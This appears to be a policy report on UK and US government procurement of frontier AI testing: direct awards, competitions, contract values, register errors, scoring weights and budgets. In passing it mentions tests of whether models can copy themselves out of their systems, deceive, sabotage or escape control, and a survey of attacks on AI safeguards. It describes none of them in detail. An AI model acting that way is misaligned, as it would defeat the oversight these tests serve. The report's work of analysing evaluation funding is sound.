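Speed is the best argument for the early direct awards. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one researcher with experience of frontier AI, and the summit was less than five months away. The AI Security Institute says that by 5 February 2024 it had begun testing advanced models before their release. Its *Our fourth progress report* describes an exercise in April 2024 that covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. Six of the ten contracts ended that month, so the suppliers' work probably contributed to it. In an open tender, bidding and the standstill period would have taken about 40 days, plus time to write the specification and score the bids. That is a long wait for an eight-week job, and a developer is unlikely to delay a release while a department runs a tender.

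However, DSIT could have run a quick competition through the RM6200 list. Small American firms may not have been on the list, but the department could have encouraged them to join. Speed also becomes a weaker justification with each repeat order. DSIT had worked with Trail of Bits for five months before awarding the firm its January 2024 contract, which was enough time to prepare a competition.

The 2015 Regulations had a separate exemption for extreme urgency, which DSIT did not claim. It would have been hard to justify, because it applied only if the buyer had neither caused the urgency nor been able to foresee it. The government had called the summit itself, and new models come out every few months.

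Scarcity of skill is a more lasting reason. An institute that doesn't yet know which suppliers are good can learn a lot from several eight-week contracts, and it can easily drop a weak one. Rethink Priorities' progress from a £155,000 trial to a £5 million contract looks like a success for this approach. It also shows the risk, because a supplier that has already worked with the institute knows its software, its staff and what they consider a good test, all of which newcomers have to guess at in their bids. DSIT could reduce this advantage by publishing more about past work, at least where the tests don't need to stay secret.

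Some test details need to stay confidential. A detailed public specification for finding "red line" knowledge in biology could help someone looking for that knowledge, and a developer that saw the tests could train its model to pass them. A buyer can still hold a competition by publishing an outline and giving the details only to bidders who sign a confidentiality agreement. DSIT cited technical reasons, not secrecy, for these awards.

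The clearest drawback of direct award is that the buyer has no competing price to compare. All nine early notices nevertheless list price as the only criterion for choosing the supplier. Trail of Bits' weekly rate rose from about £41,000 in July 2023 to £68,000 in late September for work with the same published description. The firm may have put more people on the job, and the department's negotiators presumably knew whether it had, but a competing quotation would have given them a better basis for judging the rate than the supplier's own account.

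Outsiders had little chance to object. DSIT published the first Trail of Bits contract on the day it ended and the second 18 days after it ended. A rival that hoped to work for the institute later would also hesitate to sue it. The Procurement Act's transparency notices improve on this by giving competitors reasons they can dispute. DSIT published one on Find a Tender in 2025 for a £720,000 contract with Mila, a Montreal research institute, to support the International AI Safety Report. DSIT cited Mila's work on the two previous reports and explained why it needed an outside body to hire and pay the writers.

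Direct award was a reasonable way to start in the summer of 2023, when there were almost no staff and the summit date was fixed. By early 2024 the department knew several firms in each field, and short competitions among them would have been better. These would have taken some weeks, but the extensions that spring suggest that at least four of the jobs had less firm deadlines than their original end dates implied.

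### Counting the market from faulty notices

Contract notices contain many clerical errors, which make this market harder to measure. DSIT titled the SaferAI notice "Justification". Two notices for testing contracts have only their prices as titles, "235084" for FutureHouse and "1054475" for Faculty (Find a Tender, 2024). A search of titles for "AI" or "evaluation" would miss all three. Faculty's notice also names the buyer as the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government had abolished 11 months earlier. *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (Find a Tender, 2024) lists DSIT as a "Regional or local authority".

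Contracts Finder classes four of the ten early 2024 awards as "Works", the category for construction. One is the FutureHouse contract. Its entry in Contracts Finder (2024) also lists the firm as too large to be a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), while Find a Tender lists it as an SME. The two registers differ in the same way on Pattern Labs, Turing Innovations, Gryphon, Rethink Priorities and Faculty, so an analyst could report that SMEs won nearly all of this work or hardly any of it, depending on the register used.

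Errors about the buying route matter more for the question of competition. Find Tender's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) lists the £406,100 Trail of Bits contract as a direct award for technical reasons, but Contracts Finder (2023) lists it as a call-off from a framework agreement. The box for purchases outside the regulations is also unreliable, since DSIT also ticked it for a contract under RM6200, in Find Tender's *AI Security Institute*. The SaferAI notice records a single tender but gives a lowest offer of £63,542.92 and a highest of £64,000. It also gives quality and price a weight of 100 each.

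Find a Tender's award notices for Pattern Labs, Gryphon and Rethink Priorities give only the original prices, which add up to about £618,000. With the extensions recorded in Contracts Finder, the total is about £918,000. Using Find a Tender alone would therefore miss about a third of the money, and adding the two registers together would count most of it twice. For Turing Innovations, DSIT at first posted the wrong supplier and company number, and corrected them almost two months later.

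The institute also buys things other than testing, so filtering contracts by its name does not reliably identify testing work. For example, Stotles, which republishes public tenders, lists a planned direct award to Revelio Labs for up to £80,000 of labour market data. The safest method is to match contracts across both registers by supplier and date, take the latest value, and read the free-text description of the work.

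## UK purchases by competition: the evaluation fund and the £5 million research partner

DSIT began holding competitions for the institute's work in spring 2024, and the contracts grew. Between April 2024 and December 2025, it awarded at least 13 contracts through procedures meant for competing bids. Their combined value was about £25.6 million, nearly eight times that of the direct awards in early 2024. Five of the notices give the number of bids, but the other eight give only a closing date, so some of those contracts may have had a single bidder.

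### The Evaluation Sourcing Fund

In October 2024, DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small company, to run the AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund, which would buy test tasks from outsiders (Stotles' copy of the award notice, *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*). In the notice, DSIT (2025) wrote that the institute needed outside evaluations to "massively increase" the number in its suite. DSIT also mentioned the institute's research on refusals (whether a model declines harmful requests) and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a refusal), so the fund may have covered tests of safeguards as well as dangerous skills.

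The contract ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025 and had a value of £2.3 million, or about £100,000 a week. The notice also gives a range of £0 to £5.3 million. DSIT did not explain the range, but it probably set the upper figure so that it could add money if it received enough good tests.

Under an arrangement like this, the department signs one contract with the administrator, which makes many small agreements with the people who write the tests. The administrator can advertise for proposals, check the applicants' identities, draw up their contracts and pay them. The institute still has to decide which tests are good enough, since it has the technical staff to judge them and will run them.

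Using an administrator spares DSIT from running a separate purchase for every test. A purchasing team might spend weeks on a £10,000 order, and many people who could write a good test have never sold anything to a government. However, the administrator charges for its work, and the public record doesn't go beyond the administrator. DSIT picked Smarter Society to run the fund 12 days after bids closed, but that competition doesn't show how test writers competed for the money.

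The £2.3 million almost certainly includes the payments for tests, because it would be a very high price for five months of administration alone. DSIT did not publish the split between tests and administration. The government used the same model for a smart data prize scheme, for which Contracts Finder lists a £2.48 million contract with Nesta, a charity that promotes innovation. That contract's one-line description doesn't separate fees from prize money either.

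DSIT does not appear to have published a list of who received money from the fund or a count of the tests it produced, though it had plenty of time to compile both. The award notice came out on 9 October 2025, exactly a year after the deadline for bids and more than six months after the contract ended, which was too late for firms to offer tests to Smarter Society.

### A bounty for test writers

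Some of the money may have gone to winners of a public bounty. In November 2024, AISI invited individuals and organisations to submit ideas for tests of autonomous capabilities, such as whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license agent scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and helps it recover from errors. Better scaffolding could help the institute come closer to measuring a model's full capabilities.

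Applicants first submitted a design, which one of the institute's technical staff reviewed. Those who passed got £2,000 for computing and then built the test, with feedback along the way. The institute paid the bounty only if the finished test met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a typical successful test, and more for exceptional ones.

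At those rates, the whole £2.3 million, including the money for computing, would have bought roughly 135 to 460 tasks before deducting any fee for Smarter Society. Either figure could count as a massive increase for a young institute, although a large number of tests is of little use if they are easy or measure much the same skill.

The link between the bounty and the fund is an inference. The dates fit, since the bounty opened within weeks of Smarter Society's start date and closed to submissions on 15 March 2025, 16 days before the contract ended. The purpose also fits, because AISI wanted the bounty to broaden its evaluation suite. But AISI did not mention Smarter Society in its announcement, and applicants used the institute's own form. The bounty's subject was also narrower than the fund's, so if the fund did pay for the bounty, it probably paid for other things too.

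The terms suited individuals better than companies. A researcher with two spare weeks might risk building a test that AISI then rejects, but a firm has to pay salaries either way. Even a successful task would earn the firm less than most of the direct awards of early 2024 paid in a week. AISI still received more interest than it had expected, and it extended the first deadline by two weeks.

### Capgemini as a second intermediary

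In December 2024, DSIT also hired the consultancy Capgemini as an intermediary, with the title of "Strategic Business Partner" for the institute. The contract was worth £1.875 million, with a stated upper value of £4.5 million, and ended on 31 March 2025, as Smarter Society's did. In the award notice, DSIT (2025) linked the purchase to the institute's wish to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations. It wanted Capgemini to support this with "flexibility and pace". The notice doesn't name any of these partners.

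Capgemini already had a larger contract with the institute. In April 2024, DSIT awarded the firm a £4.5 million contract as a delivery partner, to give the institute access to AI specialists inside and outside the firm (DSIT, 2024). The institute would order the work through separate statements of work. DSIT made the award three days after bids closed.

The two Capgemini contracts and the fund add up to about £8.7 million, a third of the value of the 13 contracts. Specialist testing firms could have earned a good part of that as subcontractors, or almost none of it. This uncertainty is the biggest gap in the public record of how much the institute spends on independent testers.

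### The research partner

DSIT's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, signed on 1 July 2025, is different because the winner is known and does research itself. The work concerns the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models. The notice gives no end date, but at the £20,100 a week that Rethink Priorities received for its task suites in early 2024, the money would last almost five years. If the contract runs for two years, DSIT could be paying for a team nearly two and a half times as large.

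The contract seems to have only one lot. DSIT marked the purchase as undivided, and "Lot 1" on the form has the same title as the whole contract. One supplier therefore covers both cyber and autonomous capabilities. Dividing the work would have let a firm of security engineers bid alone, even if it had little to offer on autonomous capabilities. But the institute would then have had two suppliers to manage, and the subjects overlap, since an AI agent that can break into computers is also better placed to escape control.

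It is also unclear whether Rethink Priorities mainly supplies staff, finished tests or the work of subcontractors. It holds the contract alone, and DSIT left out the section of the form that covers subcontracting. DSIT's classification of the purchase as research services and the organisation's earlier work on task suites suggest a standing team that carries out studies and writes tests as the institute needs them. Rethink Priorities could still use some of the £5 million to hire others for specialist jobs.

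The rise from a £2.5 million estimate to a £5 million contract matters to the 17 losing bidders. The winning bid may have been above the estimate, or DSIT may have added work or set a high ceiling for later orders. If bidders prepared their offers for a £2.5 million job, some might have proposed a larger team had they known the final value, and other firms might have decided to bid. DSIT may well have told all the bidders about the higher figure, but the award notice does not show whether it did.

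### How the 70/20/10 scoring works

DSIT's weights were for quality, price and social value, in that order. Social value means wider benefits such as training and local jobs, and government policy required it to have a weight of at least 10 per cent. The department did not publish its formula for turning prices into marks. A common one, used here as an illustration, gives each bid 100 times the lowest price divided by its own price, so the cheapest bid gets 100.

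Suppose bidder A asks for £5.0 million and scores 80 on quality, while bidder B asks for £2.5 million and scores 65. Both score 60 on social value. On price, B gets 100 and A gets 100 × 2.5 / 5.0, which is 50.

| Criterion | Weight | Bidder A, £5.0 million | Bidder B, £2.5 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quality | 70% | 80 × 0.7 = 56 | 65 × 0.7 = 45.5 |
| Price | 20% | 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 100 × 0.2 = 20 |
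| Social value | 10% | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 60 × 0.1 = 6 |
| Total | 100% | 72 | 71.5 |

A wins by half a point at twice the price. It loses 10 marks for charging £2.5 million more, but a quality lead of just over 14 points (10 divided by 0.7) makes up for that. If quality were weighted at 60 and price at 30, B would win by 75 to 69.

These weights are sensible for research in which a weak test may be worse than none, because it can make a dangerous model look safe. They also make the result depend heavily on the assessors' judgment of quality. B would have won if the assessors had given it 66 for quality instead of 65, and no panel can judge written proposals to within one point in a hundred.

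Another weakness of the formula is that a very low bid can change who wins, even if that bid has no chance itself. Suppose a bidder C asks for only £1.25 million, scores 30 on quality and matches the others on social value. C's total is 47, too low to win. But because C is now the cheapest, A's price score falls to 25 and B's to 50. A's total becomes 67 and B's 61.5, so A's lead grows from half a point to five and a half. Had B scored 66 on quality, C's bid would have changed the winner from B to A. With 18 bids, one very cheap offer is quite likely. A buyer can avoid the problem by scoring prices against a fixed budget.

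### A planned framework for testing services

DSIT had considered a more permanent way to buy this work. Its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) describes a planned agreement with several suppliers, worth about £19.5 million over three years. The agreement would have covered the nine fields that DSIT invited suppliers to discuss early that year, including recruiting people for studies. DSIT expected to invite bids around 1 May 2025 but doesn't seem to have done so.

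That summer it placed two £5 million contracts through the existing RM6200 list instead, one with Rethink Priorities and the other with Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. Both were in fields that the framework would have covered. Using RM6200 was quicker because DSIT did not have to set up anything new. But the framework would have been better for specialist testers, because several of them would have held places for three years and competed for each job, whereas the other 17 bidders for the Rethink Priorities contract got nothing from it.

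RM6200 is also an odd fit for AI safety research. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), for a later contract on critical infrastructure, lists the categories the department used to filter suppliers, including "Virtual Assistants and Chatbots" and "Blue Light" (the emergency services). A small firm that tests models for dangerous capabilities might not think to register under either, and so could miss an invitation.

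### Benchmarks and uplift studies

From July 2024, DSIT used competitions for the institute's work in chemistry and biology. DSIT's *LLM Bio Benchmarking* (2024) records that Deloitte won a £400,000 contract to build automated benchmarks, for which there were four bids. A few months earlier, the department had bought biology benchmarks by direct award. The four bids make it likely, though not certain, that the earlier suppliers also had rivals.

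Deloitte also won a £950,000 contract to write test questions and grading guides. It would provide experts to grade models' answers and attempt the same tasks, so that the institute could compare models' scores with human scores. Only three organisations bid in DSIT's open tender, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). Deloitte expected to subcontract laboratory studies, which made up about 9 per cent of the work, or £85,500.

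The tender was slow, taking about six months to award a 12-month contract with a possible six-month extension. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) set a deadline of 13 September 2024, a month after publication, but the department did not sign until 10 February 2025. The final price was exactly the £950,000 that DSIT had announced as its estimate. Bidders who know the budget have little reason to go below it, especially when quality counts for more than price.

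The award notice lists price as the only criterion, although the tender stated that there were others. The same entry appears in many other notices, including those for DSIT's early direct awards, and may only reflect the habit of whoever filled in the forms.

The uplift studies show the range of suppliers the institute needs. In August 2024, it bought a laboratory trial from Imperial College Projects, a company owned by Imperial College London. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which people with different levels of biology training would attempt a laboratory task with help from internet search, a leading language model or a human expert. Comparing the model group with the search group would show how much the model adds to what people can already find online, and comparing it with the expert group would show how far the model falls short of a human expert.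 Unlike a written test, a trial like this can show whether people can physically carry out a procedure. There were two bids, and the price was £210,281.

RAND Europe, the British arm of the American research organisation RAND, won a similar contract to study cyber attacks. DSIT wanted a series of studies with people of varying ability, based on the threat scenarios the institute considered most important (DSIT, 2025). Bids closed in August 2024, but DSIT did not award the contract until January 2025.

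Prolific, which supplies study participants, won a £1 million contract for multiple uplift studies a year after its direct award of January 2024, according to *PRJ_4673 Platform and Recruitment Support* (2025) on BidStats, a site that republishes contract notices. Contracts Finder (2025) classes that purchase as a restricted procedure, in which the buyer shortlists suppliers and then invites them to bid. The £5 million contract followed in August 2025, five months before the £1 million contract was due to end.

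The £5 million contract's description on Find a Tender covers about 20 uplift studies, with an average of 200 people for around four hours each, and 20 to 40 "human impacts" studies, mostly with about 1,000 people for between 10 and 90 minutes. Together these would take between 19,000 and 76,000 hours of participants' time. The contract would therefore be worth £66 to £260 per participant hour, far more than people usually earn for online studies. The institute may need participants with rare skills, or DSIT may have left room for much larger studies, since it allowed for up to 25,000 people in one. Only two companies bid, and the form records neither as British.

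### Smaller contracts compared

The table lists the smaller competitive purchases in order of date. A dash means that DSIT did not publish the number of bids.

| Supplier | Work | Dates | Value | Route | Bids |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Deloitte | Automated benchmarks in biology and chemistry | Signed July 2024 | £400,000 | RM6200 | 4 |
| Imperial College Projects | Laboratory uplift trial in biology | Signed August 2024 | £210,281 | RM6126, a list of research suppliers | 2 |
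| Faculty | Survey of safeguards and attacks | November 2024 to March 2025 | £298,630 | Dynamic purchasing system | – |
| Prolific | Participants for uplift studies | January 2025 to January 2026 | £1,000,000 | Restricted procedure | – |
| RAND Europe | Uplift studies in cyber attack | January to October 2025 | £692,955 | Dynamic purchasing system | – |
| Deloitte | Questions, grading and human comparisons in chemistry and biology | 12 months from February 2025 | £950,000 | Open tender | 3 |
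| RAND Europe | Risks of AI in critical infrastructure | January to July 2026 | £348,959 | RM6200 | – |

Faculty's job was to map the defences of selected closed AI systems and the ways an attacker could get past them. The results were for the institute's threat models, which summarise how criminals might misuse a system (DSIT, 2024). DSIT posted two notices for the contract on the same day. Both give £298,630 as the value, but the upper limit is £900,000 in one and £600,000 in the other (BidStats, *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, 2024). Someone adding up awards from a list could easily count the contract twice.

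An order form between AISI and Faculty, which may or may not be for this contract, gives the institute ownership of whatever Faculty develops. Faculty may reuse the work indefinitely, but it must notify the institute first, and the institute can refuse if it has a reasonable justification. The institute has good reason to want this control over tests that must stay confidential, but a firm that can't count on reselling its work has to recover the full cost from one customer.

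The critical infrastructure contract is the latest of the 13. DSIT hired RAND Europe to develop methods for identifying and monitoring the risks of using advanced AI in sectors such as energy or transport, so that departments and regulators can prepare (DSIT, 2026). RAND Europe has no key subcontractors. DSIT redacted the charges in the published order form and agreed to treat the technical bid and cost breakdown as commercially sensitive, so competitors can see the total price but not how it breaks down.

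The four research contracts in the table with known lengths (Faculty's, both of RAND Europe's and Deloitte's larger one) cost between £13,300 and £18,300 a week. Seven of the eight early direct awards with a named supplier cost £19,700 a week or more. This difference is consistent with competition reducing prices, but it is weak evidence because the early jobs were shorter and more urgent and may have had larger teams.

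Competition could also be quick. DSIT chose Smarter Society 12 days after the closing date, and it chose RAND Europe for the infrastructure work after two weeks. The waits for Deloitte and for RAND Europe's cyber studies were both five months, although one was an open tender and the other used a supplier list. This suggests that delays inside the department mattered more than the choice of procedure.

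### Who wins

Nine organisations won the 13 contracts, and four of them won two each. Three consultancies (Capgemini, Deloitte and Frontier Economics) won £10.7 million, or 42 per cent of the total value. Prolific won £6 million and Rethink Priorities £5 million. The notices list only two winners, Rethink Priorities and Smarter Society, as small or medium-sized businesses. Together they hold 29 per cent of the value, most of it in one contract.

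Most of the specialist testers that DSIT had hired directly are not among the nine. Those missing include Pattern Labs, Trail of Bits, FutureHouse and Gryphon Scientific, which all worked for the institute in early 2024. They may have bid and lost, worked through Capgemini or found better-paid work with AI developers. The paperwork may also have put them off. Large consultancies employ people to write public-sector bids and are already on the supplier lists, while a team of ten security researchers would have to take someone off testing to write one.

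There is a reasonable case for hiring a consultancy to do some of this work. Writing hundreds of questions, recruiting experts to answer them and checking the grades mostly takes organisation, and AISI promised Deloitte detailed guidance on every deliverable. But the knowledge of how to design a good test stays with the institute or with the experts the consultancy hires, so this approach does less to build up firms that could test models on their own.

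Earlier work for the institute seems to help suppliers win competitions. Rethink Priorities, Faculty and Prolific had all held direct awards before they won theirs, and together they hold 44 per cent of the value of the 13 contracts. DSIT (2025) wanted continuity when it hired Frontier Economics for £3 million, and asked for "a supplier who has built up the domain knowledge about AISI's work" and could start new projects quickly.

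Most of the winners are registered in Britain. The exception is Prolific, which signed its first contract through a London company but its later ones through a Delaware company. Several of the British winners belong to foreign organisations, including the French company Capgemini and RAND Europe. At least three of the early direct awards, however, went to American organisations with no British arm named in the notice. The competition rules did not exclude foreign bidders, so the shift towards British-registered suppliers probably has more to do with which organisations know about the supplier lists and have staff in Britain to do the work.

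The research partnership drew 18 bids, while the other four contracts with published figures drew between two and four each. The partnership was large and broadly defined, so many kinds of organisation could make a plausible offer. Wet-lab trials and participant platforms need facilities that few suppliers have. The institute can therefore expect much more competition for general research than for the specialised parts of testing.

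### Why so many contracts end on 31 March

The British government's financial year ends on 31 March, and departments can carry only a limited amount of unspent money into the next one. Four of the 13 contracts ended on 31 March 2025: the evaluation fund, both of Capgemini's contracts and Faculty's work on safeguards. Nesta's contract for the smart data prize ended the same day. Mila's contract for the International AI Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, according to Find a Tender.

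The date mattered more than usual in 2025 because the Treasury's multi-year settlement for departments also ran out that day. When DSIT hired Smarter Society on 21 October 2024, nine days before the Budget, the government had not yet announced budgets for the following year, so stopping the fund at the end of March was the safe choice.

It also left little time for the work. People who heard back about their bounty designs on 19 January 2025, the last day for feedback, had eight weeks to build a test before the final deadline. Capgemini had less than 15 weeks to help find partners and obtain evaluations from them. Such deadlines favour simple tests and suppliers who already know the institute's software. They also make it tempting to accept mediocre work in March rather than lose the money.

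DSIT could make longer commitments when it wanted to. The contract it awarded to Frontier Economics on 24 December 2024 runs until January 2027. The contracts with RAND Europe and Prolific also either run past the end of the financial year or are not timed to it. Under both of the longer arrangements for general research, with Frontier Economics and with Capgemini in 2024, the institute orders projects one at a time, so the department can sign early without deciding exactly what it will buy.

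Short contracts can also lead back to direct awards, because once a project depends on an outside firm's staff, even a two-week competition can look like an interruption. On 16 June 2026, DSIT (2026) published its intention to hire Avella Security on a short-term contract for specialist security and programme support at the institute, and it published the award six days later. Avella was already doing the work, and DSIT justified the purchase by the need for "immediate continuity of delivery".

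## US purchases by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US centre has bought much less outside testing than its British counterpart. Two orders for test development came to about $1.15 million in committed spending by December 2025, and the public record links one of them to the centre only indirectly. The centre gets much more help without paying for it, including models from their developers and specialists from other federal agencies.

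### Tests of chemical and biological capabilities

In autumn 2024, NIST published a sources-sought notice for help testing what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Suppliers could offer any of six services, including writing sets of questions and answers, red teaming and running human uplift studies in a laboratory. In the uplift studies, people without expert training would attempt harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. NIST wanted to know, for example, whether a model could suggest new agents, help someone evade biosecurity measures or supply the practical know-how that laboratory workers usually learn on the job.

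NIST was looking for ways to test whether frontier models could generate hypotheses for identifying chemical agents. Such testing is work for chemists and biologists. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeking Sources to Develop AI Risk Assessment Tools* incorrectly reported that the vendor would have to provide models with that ability.

NIST required suppliers to have already assessed frontier models for chemical or biological risks, and would not count work on AI products for healthcare or drug development. Few organisations could have met that condition in 2024. Signature Science (2025), a Texas consultancy that later won a place, had launched its AI safety service only in 2023.

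Replies were due on 13 November 2024, about two months before the change of administration. The new administration went ahead with the purchase. In April 2025, NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* announced a competition open to organisations of any size. NIST warned bidders that it could not make an award until officials had approved the spending under President Trump's "Department of Government Efficiency" cost-cutting order. If the approval never came, NIST could cancel the competition and would not pay bidders for their time.

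The approval evidently came, since NIST's award notice of the same title (2025) lists five winners, chosen on 14 August 2025: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Deloitte's British arm had already won two contracts for similar work from the UK institute.

Each winner received a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms for later orders but does not oblige the agency to place any. The agreements ran for one year from 18 August 2025, and NIST could extend them for up to four more years.

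The award notice gives a total ceiling of $3 million, but it is unclear whether the five suppliers share that sum. Over five years, NIST could spend an average of up to $600,000 a year if they share it, or $3 million a year if each has its own ceiling. A shared ceiling seems more likely, because under the Institute for Progress's planning assumptions the centre has only about $1 million a year for all its contracts and grants.

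SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, received an order for $331,800 on 17 October 2025, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. This was the only order under its agreement by December. The order would pay for about one technical employee for a year, at the $350,000 that the Institute for Progress allows for each. SecureBio (2026) nevertheless counts it as a major government contract, which suggests that this market is small.

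### Tests of hacking skills

HigherGov (2025), which republishes federal contract data, lists a one-year NIST order to Analygence, a small business, for tasks that test the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models. The order began on 1 September 2025 and is worth up to $2,095,338. About three months in, NIST had committed $813,700, or 39 per cent of the maximum. Because NIST pays Analygence by the hour, it bears most of the risk if a good test takes longer to write than expected.

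NIST received only two bids for the order, which it placed through an existing arrangement for cybersecurity and privacy support. Only firms already on that arrangement could compete. Specialists such as Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs, which had written cyber evaluations for the UK institute, could not have bid directly unless they were on it.

The cyber order probably came from the centre, although its record names NIST and doesn't mention the centre. Its internal reference is OU00-25-NEW-055. The chemical and biological agreements, which were definitely for the centre, have a reference that differs only in the last digit, OU00-25-NEW-053. HigherGov also lists an order for help with NIST's AI standards work, but that order's reference begins with OU77.

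In March 2025, NIST (2025) also looked for suppliers in two other fields. It asked who could write tests of models' ability to do software engineering and AI research, and provide data on how long the same tasks take human experts. It also wanted tests for sabotage, deception and whether a model could copy itself out of the systems that hold it. This work was no less concerned with risk than the work NIST had sought in 2024, but the new notice was politically more cautious. NIST had opened the 2024 notice by mentioning AI's "enormous opportunities as well as significant present and future harms", and in 2025 it mentioned only the opportunities.

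The other inquiry, in September 2025, was for test data, including annotation and translation. NIST's *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025) shows that NIST tests AI in many of its programmes, so a notice about AI evaluation isn't necessarily for the centre.

### Hosting for open-weight models

Running a large open-weight model takes expensive chips and some skill. On 24 February 2026, NIST published a notice, *AI Model Hosting and Inference*, to find companies that could do this for the centre. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it.

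The centre wanted a host that could have a new model running within a few business days of its release. It also wanted to increase its use sharply during a test without reserving all the capacity in advance, and to pay typical industry prices. Two of the other requirements matter especially for evaluation:

- The host must check that it is running each model correctly, including its reasoning and its use of software tools. A badly configured model can fail tasks that it would otherwise pass, and the centre could then underestimate what the model can do.
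- The host must not keep the data from the tests. If the questions leaked, developers could train later models on them and the scores would mean little.

Replies were due on 10 March, according to Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk. That day NIST issued a revised notice, *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), which moved the deadline to 16 March and added three requirements. The centre wanted to send raw text to a model without the chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking. It also wanted direct access to the processors so that it could run any program that needs them. New security rules would require hosts to keep all equipment and data in the United States, use government-validated encryption and follow NIST's standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information.

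These changes probably reduced the number of companies that could compete. A company that rents processors and sells only access to models may not be able to give customers direct control of the hardware. NIST also preferred hosts with certifications such as FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, and CMMC Level 2, a security standard for defence contractors. Large cloud companies are much more likely to have these than start-ups, and a start-up would have had only six days to respond to the revision. However, NIST didn't make the certifications compulsory, and it said it might reserve the contract for small businesses.

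NIST expected to issue a request for quotation by the end of March 2026 and award the contract by the end of June. It does not appear to have published either a request or an award. It may have dropped the plan, used computing it already had, or placed an order through one of the government's existing cloud agreements, which might not produce a public notice under the same title. The last explanation is plausible because NIST had asked respondents to list any such agreements they were on.

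The centre could test at least some open-weight models without the new contract. According to NIST, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, when competition for the contract would barely have started even on a fast schedule.

### What the centre gets without paying

The table sets the two traceable orders beside the centre's main unpaid arrangements.

| What the centre gets | Provider | Arrangement | Money |
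|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological evaluation work | SecureBio | Order under a basic ordering agreement | $331,800 committed |
| Cyber test tasks (probably for the centre) | Analygence | Order for labour hours | $813,700 committed, up to $2.1 million |
| Models before and after release | Developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary access agreements | No payment announced |
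| Evaluators and expert feedback | Other federal agencies | TRAINS Taskforce | No payment announced |
| Methods for testing confidential systems | OpenMined | CRADA | NIST cannot pay the partner |

The access agreements are the most valuable of these. Many of the more than 40 evaluations that the centre had completed by May 2026 relied on them, and they gave it access to unreleased models that no supplier could have sold it. According to NIST, the Commerce Department renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

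The TRAINS Taskforce is a group of experts from across the government who work on AI and national security. They regularly give the centre feedback and may take part in its evaluations. The centre can therefore consult government specialists in weapons or cyber attack without hiring them, and may have little reason to pay a consultancy for the same expertise. But these experts have other jobs, and the centre can't order their agencies to release them when a developer offers a model at short notice.

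The centre also gets free advice from the public. For example, it has invited comments on draft practices for automated benchmark testing (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

The centre's allocation is about $10 million a year, which gives it good reason to prefer unpaid agreements like these to contracts. A contract uses up money that could pay for staff, and employees have to write the specification, compare the bids and check the work. It may also need approvals that take months. An unpaid agreement takes staff time and legal work but no competitive bidding, and it can start before Congress settles the budget. But the centre has little control over unpaid partners. It can't insist on a deadline or demand that they redo poor work, and they will favour projects that help their own products.

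Limited funding is only part of the explanation. Even with a much larger budget, the centre would depend on developers for access to unreleased models, as the UK institute does. But it could pay independent specialists to design more of the tests.

An unpaid project can help a start-up enter the market. The start-up gets to know the centre's staff, learns what they consider a convincing test, and can mention the work to investors and private customers. A CRADA partner can also normally choose an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions that the laboratory's staff make under the agreement, and the laboratory can keep some of the results confidential for up to five years.

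Unpaid work for the agency can cost a firm more than it expects. Assigning two engineers half-time for a year would cost about $350,000 at the Institute for Progress's rate, slightly more than SecureBio's whole order. A company with investors or large grants can afford that, but one that depends on contract revenue probably can't. Free work may also make the agency less willing to pay for the same service later. And if the firm helps write the requirements for a later purchase, federal conflict-of-interest rules may keep it from bidding.

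The centre also gives away some of its own work. Under its memorandum with the General Services Administration, it will help produce guidelines for testing AI systems before agencies adopt them and tools for measuring their performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). Firms that sell testing methods to agencies could lose business to these free resources, but firms that run tests might gain, because agencies would have a common method and could still need help using it.

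### Set-asides and first-time contractors

US contracting officers must generally reserve a contract for small businesses if at least two are likely to make acceptable offers at fair prices. The size limit depends on the industry. It was $19 million in annual revenue for the chemical and biological work and $40 million for model hosting, so most specialist testing firms would qualify.

The Analygence order was a small-business set-aside. The chemical and biological competition was open, which helped SecureBio, a non-profit, because only for-profit businesses can count as small under these rules. Many of the best-known organisations that test frontier models are also non-profits. They can bid against Deloitte in an open competition, but they can't be the main contractor on a set-aside, however small they are.

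A small firm that wins a set-aside for services can pay no more than half of what it receives to firms that would not have qualified for the set-aside. On a $1 million order, that leaves at most $500,000 for a university laboratory or a large consultancy. The rule prevents a small firm from acting as a front for a large one, but it complicates some evaluations. For example, a five-person company could be able to design an uplift study but need to spend most of the money on someone else's laboratory.

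NIST awarded the AI standards order mentioned above to GBS Solutions through the federal 8(a) programme, which lets agencies award contracts without competition to member small firms owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people. Membership is temporary, and HigherGov expects GBS Solutions to leave the programme in February 2028.

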